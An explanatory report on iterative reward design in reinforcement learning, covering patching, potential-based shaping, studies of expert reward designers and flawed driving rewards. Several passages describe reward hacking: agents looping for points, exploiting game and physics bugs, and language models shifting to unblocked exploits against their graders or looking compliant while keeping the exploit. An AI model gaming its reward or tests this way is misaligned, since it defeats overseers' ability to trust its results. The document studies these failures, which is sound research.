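# Repeated reward redesign in reinforcement learning: how many rounds it takes, what ends it, and what automation changes

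## What a reward redesign loop is

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated room, and after each action it receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximize its total reward. An engineer has to write the formula that produces the rewards, and the formula seldom works at the first attempt. The agent may collect a high total through behaviour that nobody wanted, or it may learn nothing. The engineer then changes the formula and trains the agent again, often several times. This process is called iterative reward design, and it is common. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward formula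 by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records that researchers also call the process "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks.

### A grid with food and water

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a task small enough to show every part of the process. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four rooms. One corner holds food and another holds water. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The experimenters wanted the agent to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so water matters only because the agent cannot eat while thirsty.

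The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action from its current state, which in this task consists of its position and whether it is hungry or thirsty. In larger tasks the policy is usually a neural network. The reward function is the formula that gives the agent a number at each step, and Singh and colleagues kept theirs very simple: one number for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount on later ones:

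$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the value in this experiment, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 0.82 of the same reward now. At 0.5, a reward only ten steps away would count for less than a thousandth, so the agent would have little incentive to cross the grid for food. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that the agent in effect looks ahead about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps at 0.99.

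An engineer who knows that the agent must drink before it can eat might give it a reward of 1 for every step on which it is not thirsty, and no more than 1 for having eaten. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can then approach a return of 100 without ever eating. When Booth and colleagues reused the task, they excluded rewards of this kind in advance, because the best policy under them is to walk to the water and stay there. Behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted is an exploit, also called reward hacking or specification gaming in the literature.

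### The reward and the task metric

The number of steps without hunger is the task metric, the measure by which the designer judges the trained agent. Singh and colleagues called it fitness. They tested 3,240 reward functions, letting each agent live for 75,000 steps. Using the metric itself as the reward, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, worked very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. Every reward function that beat the best one based purely on the metric gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. The size of this penalty mattered, and performance peaked at a difference of 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly because they gave too much reward for not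 being thirsty.

Engineers can have good reason to use a reward that differs from the task metric. Booth and colleagues point out that many task metrics are sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An agent that has never succeeded learns nothing from the zeros, so engineers add shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate steps. But the agent can earn each added reward in ways the designer did not foresee.

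Singh and colleagues turned this into a search problem, which later authors write as

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, A(R) is the policy that the training procedure A produces under the reward R, and F is the task metric. The expectation averages over randomness in training and, in the grid, over which corners held food and water, since these varied from one agent's life to the next. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adopted the same formulation for a system in which a language model writes R.

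An engineer cannot judge a reward just by reading it, because its quality depends on A, the training procedure used with it. Training may stop well short of the best policy, so even a reward whose best policy is exactly the right one can produce a useless agent. Roy therefore restates the engineer's problem as finding the reward under which this algorithm, with its known weaknesses, yields a satisfactory policy. The engineer can try every combination in a grid with four numbers to set, but with a robot hand that is impossible, so the engineer has to guess a reward, train the agent and look at the result.

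### One round

A round is one pass through that process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates the terms with a robot arm that should lift a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The engineer writes a reward with separate parts for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it, and uses it to train a policy. The engineer then measures the fraction of ten attempts that end in a successful hold, which is the task metric, and preferably also watches the policy in action. If the score is 0.4 and the arm drops the cube as soon as it reaches the target height, the engineer increases the reward for holding and a new round begins.

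Even experts find it hard to work out the effect of a reward change beforehand, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting changes their weight, and the parts compete with one another. Roy tested how this difficulty grows with the number of requirements. An agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three extra requirements, which were looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and not running out of energy 99% of the time. Roy added a penalty to the reward for each requirement and tried seven sizes for each penalty. With the marker alone, all seven settings met the requirement, and many of the agents also navigated well. With the marker and the lava, two of the 49 settings produced a good agent that met both requirements. With all three requirements, none of the 343 settings did. Penalties that were too small had no effect, and ones that were too large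 distracted the agent from the goal.

### Three reasons for revising

Published accounts tend to use the phrase "tuning the reward" regardless of which problem prompted the change, but only one kind of problem is relevant to whether exploits run out.

The agent may have exploited the reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is penalised for visible clutter and might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. They distinguish gaming the training signal from breaking constraints that developers thought the environment imposed. If the agent exploits a physics bug, for instance, developers may need to fix the simulator rather than the reward. A change to either is a patch if it is meant to stop an observed exploit.

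Or the agent may have failed to learn, like the agents in the grid that received reward only for being fed. Their reward specified the goal correctly but gave too little guidance for reaching it. The usual remedy is shaping, which can introduce a new exploit that then needs a different kind of revision.

A third possibility is that the agent did the task in a way its designer disliked. For example, the arm may hold the cube for the full two seconds but jerk the whole time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scores completion and naturalness separately, and its two human judges' ratings correlated at 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. Revisions for style may therefore have no clear stopping point, since two people watching the same video will not always agree that the work is finished.

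An engineer can often tell these situations apart by comparing the return with the task metric. A high return with a low metric suggests an exploit, and if both are low, the agent has probably not learned. If both are high and the engineer is still unhappy, the problem may be style, or the metric may miss part of what the engineer wants. The same paper found that the standard walking and crawling scores in one set of simulated humanoid tasks reward policies that do neither recognisably. Whether such flailing is bad style or an exploit depends on whether the designer would accept it as walking, which the scores don't measure.

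### What counts as a revision

Some accounts of reward design list every version with its result, while others mention only "some tuning" before describing the final agent. A revision therefore counts only if the source documents both the change and a new training run.

The first reward counts as a round, so a case with one documented revision has two rounds. A proposed fix counts only if it was used in training. Roy's 343 settings count as one round because Roy chose them all in advance, without using the behaviour under one to choose the next. The totals are lower bounds because engineers seldom write up abandoned attempts.

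### Does patching converge?

Patching a reward may not bring it closer to being finished. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, explained why in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. They penalise heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the known drugs, and it tries to invent a new one. In symbols, the AI's goal on round i is U_i, and the best outcome it can attain is X_i, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which gives a new goal U_{i+1} and seems to work for a while. Then the AI becomes more capable, gains more options, and settles on an outcome X_{i+1} that differs from X_i by just enough to escape the penalty. According to an earlier wording of the entry on LessWrong, the AI need not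 secretly want what the programmers forbade. When a penalty rules out its top-ranked option, the AI moves to the next one, which may well be very similar.

The argument requires an agent that searches for whatever scores best, a domain too rich for anyone to list the close variants of a bad solution, and a goal that the designer cannot state exactly. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition, because a ban on the centre square leaves no near-copy of the centre to move to. Chess does not meet the third, so chess programs do not require endless patches to their definition of winning. Most reward engineers work somewhere between tic-tac-toe and Yudkowsky's example. They usually retrain the same algorithm in the same simulator, so the space of possible behaviour does not widen between rounds as it does in his example, but a simulated body with many joints can still move in more ways than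 anyone can list. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied beneath the entry that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", and thought it unlikely that anyone would build advanced systems that way, though reward engineers routinely do this on a small scale.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), this condition holds only if the two rewards rank policies identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward teaches nothing. Patching an imperfect reward will therefore not make it safe against every policy. However, an engineer only needs training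 to find a good policy, and the theorem leaves open whether it will.

Researchers have begun to test directly whether blocking some exploits shifts a model to others, so far in language models. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model in training could use three families of exploits against the tests that graded it. When the experimenters blocked two families, the model shifted to the third, which made up 85–91% of all exploits in each run. This matches the prediction, though the experimenters had deliberately left the third family available. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) followed patching for 100 iterations in five simulated environments. Scores levelled off early, but newly found loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches changed the reward's wording without removing the mechanism of the exploit, and later outputs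 often used the same mechanism while looking more compliant.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) are more hopeful about agents in simulated control tasks. They conjecture that the manual loop can eventually produce usable rewards, though slowly and with a lot of expertise. They argue that a reward that trains a very bad policy may be wrong about only a few transitions (individual steps from one state to the next), and that correcting those may be enough. How often this is true of real tasks has to be judged from the documented cases.

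## How a patch changes which behaviour pays best

Correcting the reward on a few transitions can affect many policies, because changing the reward for a common step changes the return of every policy that takes it. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a reward function as an ordering of policies by expected return, which each revision may rearrange. A patch can lower the exploit's rank without making the intended behaviour rank first.

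Knox illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that receives 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. Under this reward, a drive that ends in a crash can rank above staying parked, even though both numbers look sensible. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while a car that stays parked has a return of 0. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed this comparison, seven had the same fault.

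Few changes to a reward function are certain to preserve how it ranks policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number always does. Adding the same number to every reward is certain to do so only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. If an episode can end early, at a goal or in a crash, a constant bonus favours long episodes and a constant penalty favours short ones. Most other changes can reorder policies, even small ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small addition to the reward for one of them can switch the optimal policy entirely to that action.

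### Staying at the water or commuting

The grid with food and water is small enough to work out a patch's effect by hand. Booth and colleagues, who call the task Hungry Thirsty, used a four-by-four version for most of their experts and ended each episode after 200 steps. The rules for eating and drinking are those of the original grid, so the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step and then cannot eat until it drinks. The walk between food and water takes 3 steps in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest.

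One expert ranked the four possible conditions from worst to best and chose rewards to match: −1.0 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1.0 for fed and not thirsty. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. They give no calculations for this result, and the estimates that follow are this report's own. These estimates compare average reward per step over a long run, ignoring discounting and the 200-step limit.

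An agent that stays at the water becomes thirsty after ten steps on average and needs one more step to drink. It therefore receives a reward of 0.3 ten times and −1.0 once, an average of (3 − 1)/11, or about 0.18 per step.

An agent that commutes eats for ten steps until it gets thirsty, walks d steps back to the water at −1.0 each, drinks, and walks d steps to the food at 0.3 each. Its average is

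$$\frac{10 - d + 0.3d}{10 + 2d}$$

which comes to 0.49 at distance 3 and 0.13 at distance 9. Commuting beats staying when the food is near and loses when it is far away.

The natural patch is to lower the reward for standing hungry at the water from 0.3 to 0. Staying then averages −1/11, or about −0.09, while commuting averages 0.44 at distance 3 and 0.04 at distance 9, so the patch seems to work in both layouts.

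However, this estimate is too kind to the commuter. It allows ten steps of eating after every drink, as if thirst could not strike on the way to the food. The ten steps really begin at the water, and the chance of still not being thirsty after a walk of nine steps is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If thirst strikes on the way, the agent has to turn round without having eaten. The outward walk then lasts w = 10(1 − 0.9^d) steps on average, the walk back takes just as long, and only 10 − w steps remain for eating. With b as the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, commuting averages

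$$\frac{(10 - w) + bw - w}{10 + w}$$

where w is about 2.7 at distance 3 and 6.1 at distance 9.

| Reward for hungry, not thirsty | Distance | Staying | Commuting, first estimate | Commuting, with thirst on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.09 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 9 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.14 |

So the patch works at distance 3 but fails at distance 9. Adding the step spent drinking and the −0.35 after the last mouthful gives the patched commuter 0.24 at distance 3 and −0.20 at distance 9, which doesn't change the outcome. The formula can also be checked on another expert's reward, which gave −0.05 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for each of the two mixed conditions and 1.0 for fed and not thirsty. Commuting then yields more than the alternative at distance 3 (0.67 against 0.45) and less at distance 9 (0.41 against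 0.45), which agrees with the best policies Booth and colleagues computed.

After retraining in the hardest layout, the agent would still sit at the water, but for a different reason. The old reward made it stay because standing there was rewarded, whereas under the new one it stays because leaving is penalised more than staying. An engineer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the patch had done nothing. The remaining problem is the −1.0 penalty, which the agent incurs all the way back to the water. One of the experts realised the same thing about their own reward. If that penalty is also halved, commuting yields 0.05 at distance 9 and staying yields −0.05. The repair therefore takes two changes, and the original exploit gave no indication that the second was needed.

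### What different patches block, and what they can cause

A penalty is the most direct response to an exploit, but its size is hard to choose. In one example from Knox, a successful drive has a reward of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is still better than parking. Parking becomes better only if the penalty exceeds 90. But an agent that has just begun to learn may crash on most trips, and with a penalty that large, the best policy it has found so far may be never to move. Very large penalties can also fail because some training code clips rewards to a fixed range. In another of Knox's examples, the reward is −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for a collision becomes no larger than the reward for arriving.

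When an agent collects the same reward again and again, the engineer can cap the reward or give it only once. The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets that later reappear, and Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting three of them repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Rewarding each target only once would stop the agent from earning points this way. A Pokémon agent that kept collecting a reward for healing had the same kind of problem. But some tasks require repetition. A one-time reward for drinking would give the Hungry Thirsty agent no encouragement on its second trip to the water. If the cap allows more than one reward, the agent may collect rewards up to the cap before doing anything else. The agent also has to be able to observe what it has already collected, because otherwise the same action in what looks like the same state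 is rewarded on one occasion and not on the next.

Changing a weight keeps every part of the reward but alters the exchange rate between them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle agent that should balance and ride to a distant goal, with a bonus for balancing on top of the reward for arriving. The accumulated balancing bonus may outweigh the goal, and the agent may ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. The slides call careful balancing of the two rewards possible but tricky in practice, and a short calculation shows why. If arriving pays G and ends the episode, the agent gives up all later balancing bonuses when it arrives. A bonus of x per step for ever is worth x/(1 − γ), so arriving pays better only if

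$$x < (1 - \gamma)\,G$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus must stay below 1% of the goal reward. At 0.999 the limit is 0.1%. An engineer who sets the bonus at 0.5% and later raises the discount factor to 0.999, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, will bring the circling back without changing the reward. A reward that works only with the settings used to tune it suffers from reward overfitting. Lowering the bonus's weight also weakens the guidance the bonus was meant to provide.

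The engineer may instead alter the environment or the available actions. This can make an exploit impossible, whereas a penalty only makes it less rewarding. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to fight battles in the game StarCraft II. The agents found that if their units ran out of the area they controlled, the game's own competent AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. A penalty for leaving the area would have kept the exploit open to any agent that gained more reward from the help than it lost to the penalty.

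A changed environment gives agents new physics to exploit. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it endlessly. The designers enclosed the playing area with walls and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the enclosing wall, where the seekers could not use them. That exploit depended on the kind of barrier the patch had introduced. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. Preventing this would require changing the action set.

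Some environment rules prevent exploits by accident. Many simulated walking tasks end the episode when the robot's torso drops too low, mainly to save computing time and help learning. When researchers removed this rule while searching for varied gaits, the humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

An engineer can constrain the policy itself to stay near known behaviour, by starting training from a policy that imitates people or by penalising the agent for departing from a reference motion. Researchers used an imitation constraint on Cassie, a two-legged robot. Such constraints rule out most strange solutions, since nobody demonstrates them, but they also make it harder for the agent to improve on the demonstrations, and they do little against exploits close to normal behaviour.

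Dharna and colleagues report a case of the last kind from Minecraft. OpenAI researchers first trained an agent to imitate videos of human play, then improved it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining items. Clicking an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory quickly enough made the item appear without being crafted. The agent could not use these items but was still rewarded for them. An agent that started from the general imitation model learned this trick and failed to acquire even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. An agent that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not learn it. The researchers hypothesise that the second model had a stronger habit of gathering materials and making basic tools properly. If so, imitation helped only when it covered the exact step where the exploit was possible.

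### Rewarding net progress

The remaining kind of patch concerns rewards for getting closer to a goal, which can lead an agent to move in loops if moving away is not penalised. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes an early case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point.

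Klassen shows the fault with a line of states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. An engineer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. With no discounting, an agent can repeat this until it has collected far more than 100. The engineer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each step back. Going forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did under the original reward.

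Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised the cure as potential-based shaping. The engineer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be the negative of the distance to the goal. For each move from s to the next state s′, the agent receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

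The discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

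If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the engineer sets the potential there to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence its starting state. The old and new returns therefore differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) argues. This means the ranking of policies stays the same, and the optimal ones remain optimal.

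The same argument works for single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, the best action doesn't change.

Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop add up to exactly zero, because the loop ends at the potential where it began. Discounting leaves a small remainder. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring cells in a six-step loop at γ = 0.99. If the agent is rewarded for progress and is not penalised for retreat, endless looping can be worth about 2.0. Under potential-based shaping, one lap leaves at most about 0.06. This remainder gives looping no advantage, because the bonuses on any endless path still add up to −Φ(s₀).

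In Hungry Thirsty, an engineer could use this method to encourage drinking without rewarding the agent for staying at the water. The underlying reward would be 1 for every fed step and 0 otherwise. The potential would be 0.3 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The agent would then gain about 0.3 when a drink ends its thirst and lose about the same amount when thirst returns. An agent that never leaves the water gains nothing over time, while one that commutes over distance 9 still averages about 0.24 per step from eating. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast for simulated humanoids, where a direct shaping reward depends on how good the current state is and the potential-based version depends on improvement.

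In theory, an engineer can also revise Φ between rounds without creating a new exploit, because no choice of Φ changes the ranking. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, without assumptions about the task's rewards and dynamics, only bonuses equivalent to potential-based ones are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. For a particular task, more changes may be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

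### Where the guarantee ends

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agent still has to find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of its future return. A good potential therefore acts as a good initial estimate. The ideal potential equals the highest return attainable from each state, but an engineer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

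A poor potential can mislead an agent for some time. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the example of an agent halfway to its goal that could step into lava, which ends the episode. The potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Since terminal states must have potential zero, stepping into the lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns an immediate bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so they differ only in the task's own reward. An agent that has not yet learned to look that far ahead may well be drawn to the lava.

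Time limits cause a different problem. When one ends an episode in a non-terminal state, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish, so the total bonus depends on the agent's final state. Even adding a constant c to every potential changes the ranking of behaviours. It lowers the total bonus by c in episodes that end at the goal or in the lava, but by only c(1 − γᵀ) in those that run out of time. With a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, running out of time gains about 0.37c relative to finishing.

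The theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces attempts to relax this assumption. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into potential-based form in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their own method shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training.

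Engineers seldom use these methods where they might help. Knox examined eight autonomous driving papers with shaped rewards, and none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe. None explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward either, so an engineer cannot tell which part of the reward the theorem protects.

A potential-based bonus preserves the best policy under the underlying reward, whether or not that reward is right. If an engineer added one to the first expert's original reward values in Hungry Thirsty, the best policy at distance 9 would still be to stay at the water. In CoastRunners, staying in the lagoon scored higher than finishing the course normally, so with the game score as the underlying reward, no potential-based bonus would make finishing the race the better policy.

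## How people revise rewards, and methods that guide them

When the underlying reward is wrong, an engineer has to notice the fault and rewrite the reward. Booth and colleagues found in a survey that 92% of practitioners do this by trial and error. They also observed 30 participants, who each had an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water.

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Booth and colleagues call them experts, although anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify. Each participant wrote the four rewards, chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained agents while thinking aloud. Participants whose submissions performed among the top ten received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants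 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the experimenters gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first one. The time limit ended the process, so this average does not show how many rounds the task takes. All but one participant (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

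Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy under the task metric. The test doesn't involve a learning algorithm, so a reward that fails it makes the wrong behaviour optimal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when the two were in opposite corners.

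Some participants may never have seen the hard layout, in which food and water are in opposite corners. Each new agent got a random placement of food and water, and four of the 12 possible placements were of this kind, so someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing one.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each of the four conditions was and ranking them. The first expert in the previous section did this. The ranking itself was sensible, but an agent maximises its total reward over time, so it may gain more by staying indefinitely in a moderately rewarded state than by reaching a better one. Booth and colleagues identify overlooking how reward accumulates as the main cause of the invalid rewards, and note that earlier research found the same habit in non-experts who trained agents by giving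 feedback.

Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation, and knowing about it did not always help. One participant warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". Yet the same participant's reward function gave 0.5 for that condition and failed in the hardest layout.

Half of the participants named a specific fault at least once before changing a reward. Others openly guessed. One said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

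### Rewards that work with only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also looked for reward overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard deep learning algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) with fixed settings. They counted a submission as overfitted if one of the participant's other rewards beat it by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 submissions (68%) were overfitted.

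The threshold is fairly low, since 20,000 steps is only four steps per 200-step episode, and a shortfall with one algorithm was enough to meet it. Some gaps were far larger. One participant tried a reward under which DDQN agents were fed for about 28 steps per episode, but submitted one under which they were fed for about 0.2.

A larger experiment without participants measured how much the ranking of rewards depends on the training setup. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, and varied either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. They then trained agents with four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants wrote. For each pair of setups, they compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated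 ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rewards | Setups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
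| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that the two setups rank a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of rewards the same way. Setups with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 therefore agree on about 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even PPO and A2C, the most similar pair, agree on only about 62%.

Chance probably explains part of this, because ten agents per reward are too few to reliably rank rewards that perform about equally well. But some differences held up when Booth and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times. One reward yielded between 5,000 and 20,000 fed steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8. An engineer who finishes patching a reward and then switches algorithm may therefore have to start again.

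### Rewards in published driving research

Hungry Thirsty is a toy task, and the participants had only an hour. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards from published research. They reviewed 19 papers and studied ten in detail, asking the papers' authors for missing information. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The eight author teams that explained how they arrived at their reward had all written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

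At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, avoid changing lanes or steer straight, which is usually but not always good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One team that trained a car in a racing game reported that the car took poor lines through the course partly because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

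Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison ranked a drive ending in a crash above staying parked, as the previous section mentioned. To assess the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each reward would accept. They looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

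If success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, the reward favours driving whenever the chance of success exceeds 5/6, which means more than five completed trips per crash. Knox and colleagues converted such thresholds into kilometres per crash and compared them with accident figures for American drivers. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving with a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard, but neither point comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

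A severe crash penalty may teach an unskilled driving agent never to move. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the correct penalty in a separate true reward. Training can then start with a smaller penalty and raise it to the true value as the agent's driving improves.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no blatant exploits, such as cars driving in circles, in the papers it reviews, and suggests that trial and error had already removed them. If so, the designers had fixed the problems they could see in the trained cars' behaviour but left faults in the reward that a calculation on paper would have exposed. Those faults could surface later, if a stronger algorithm or longer training finds a policy that exploits them.

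Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate in two situations. Designers may use it to tune a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true reward. They may also change the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what the task requires, as long as the change only reflects what they learned.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer who has tested a robot only on grass and dirt has not decided what it should do on lava. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the robot treat the reward it was given as evidence about the true reward, and interpret that evidence in light of the environments the designer tested in.

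They consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. The designer writes weights w̃ for a training environment M̃, while the true weights are w*. The model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and φ(ξ) lists its features. The policy π describes how the designer expects a robot with the written reward to behave in the training environment, so the expectation is the average true return of that behaviour. The formula assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the true reward. The parameter β measures how reliable the designer is. When β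 is zero, all written rewards are equally likely, so the robot learns nothing from the one it was given.

The robot reverses the formula with Bayes' rule to find out which true rewards are plausible:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

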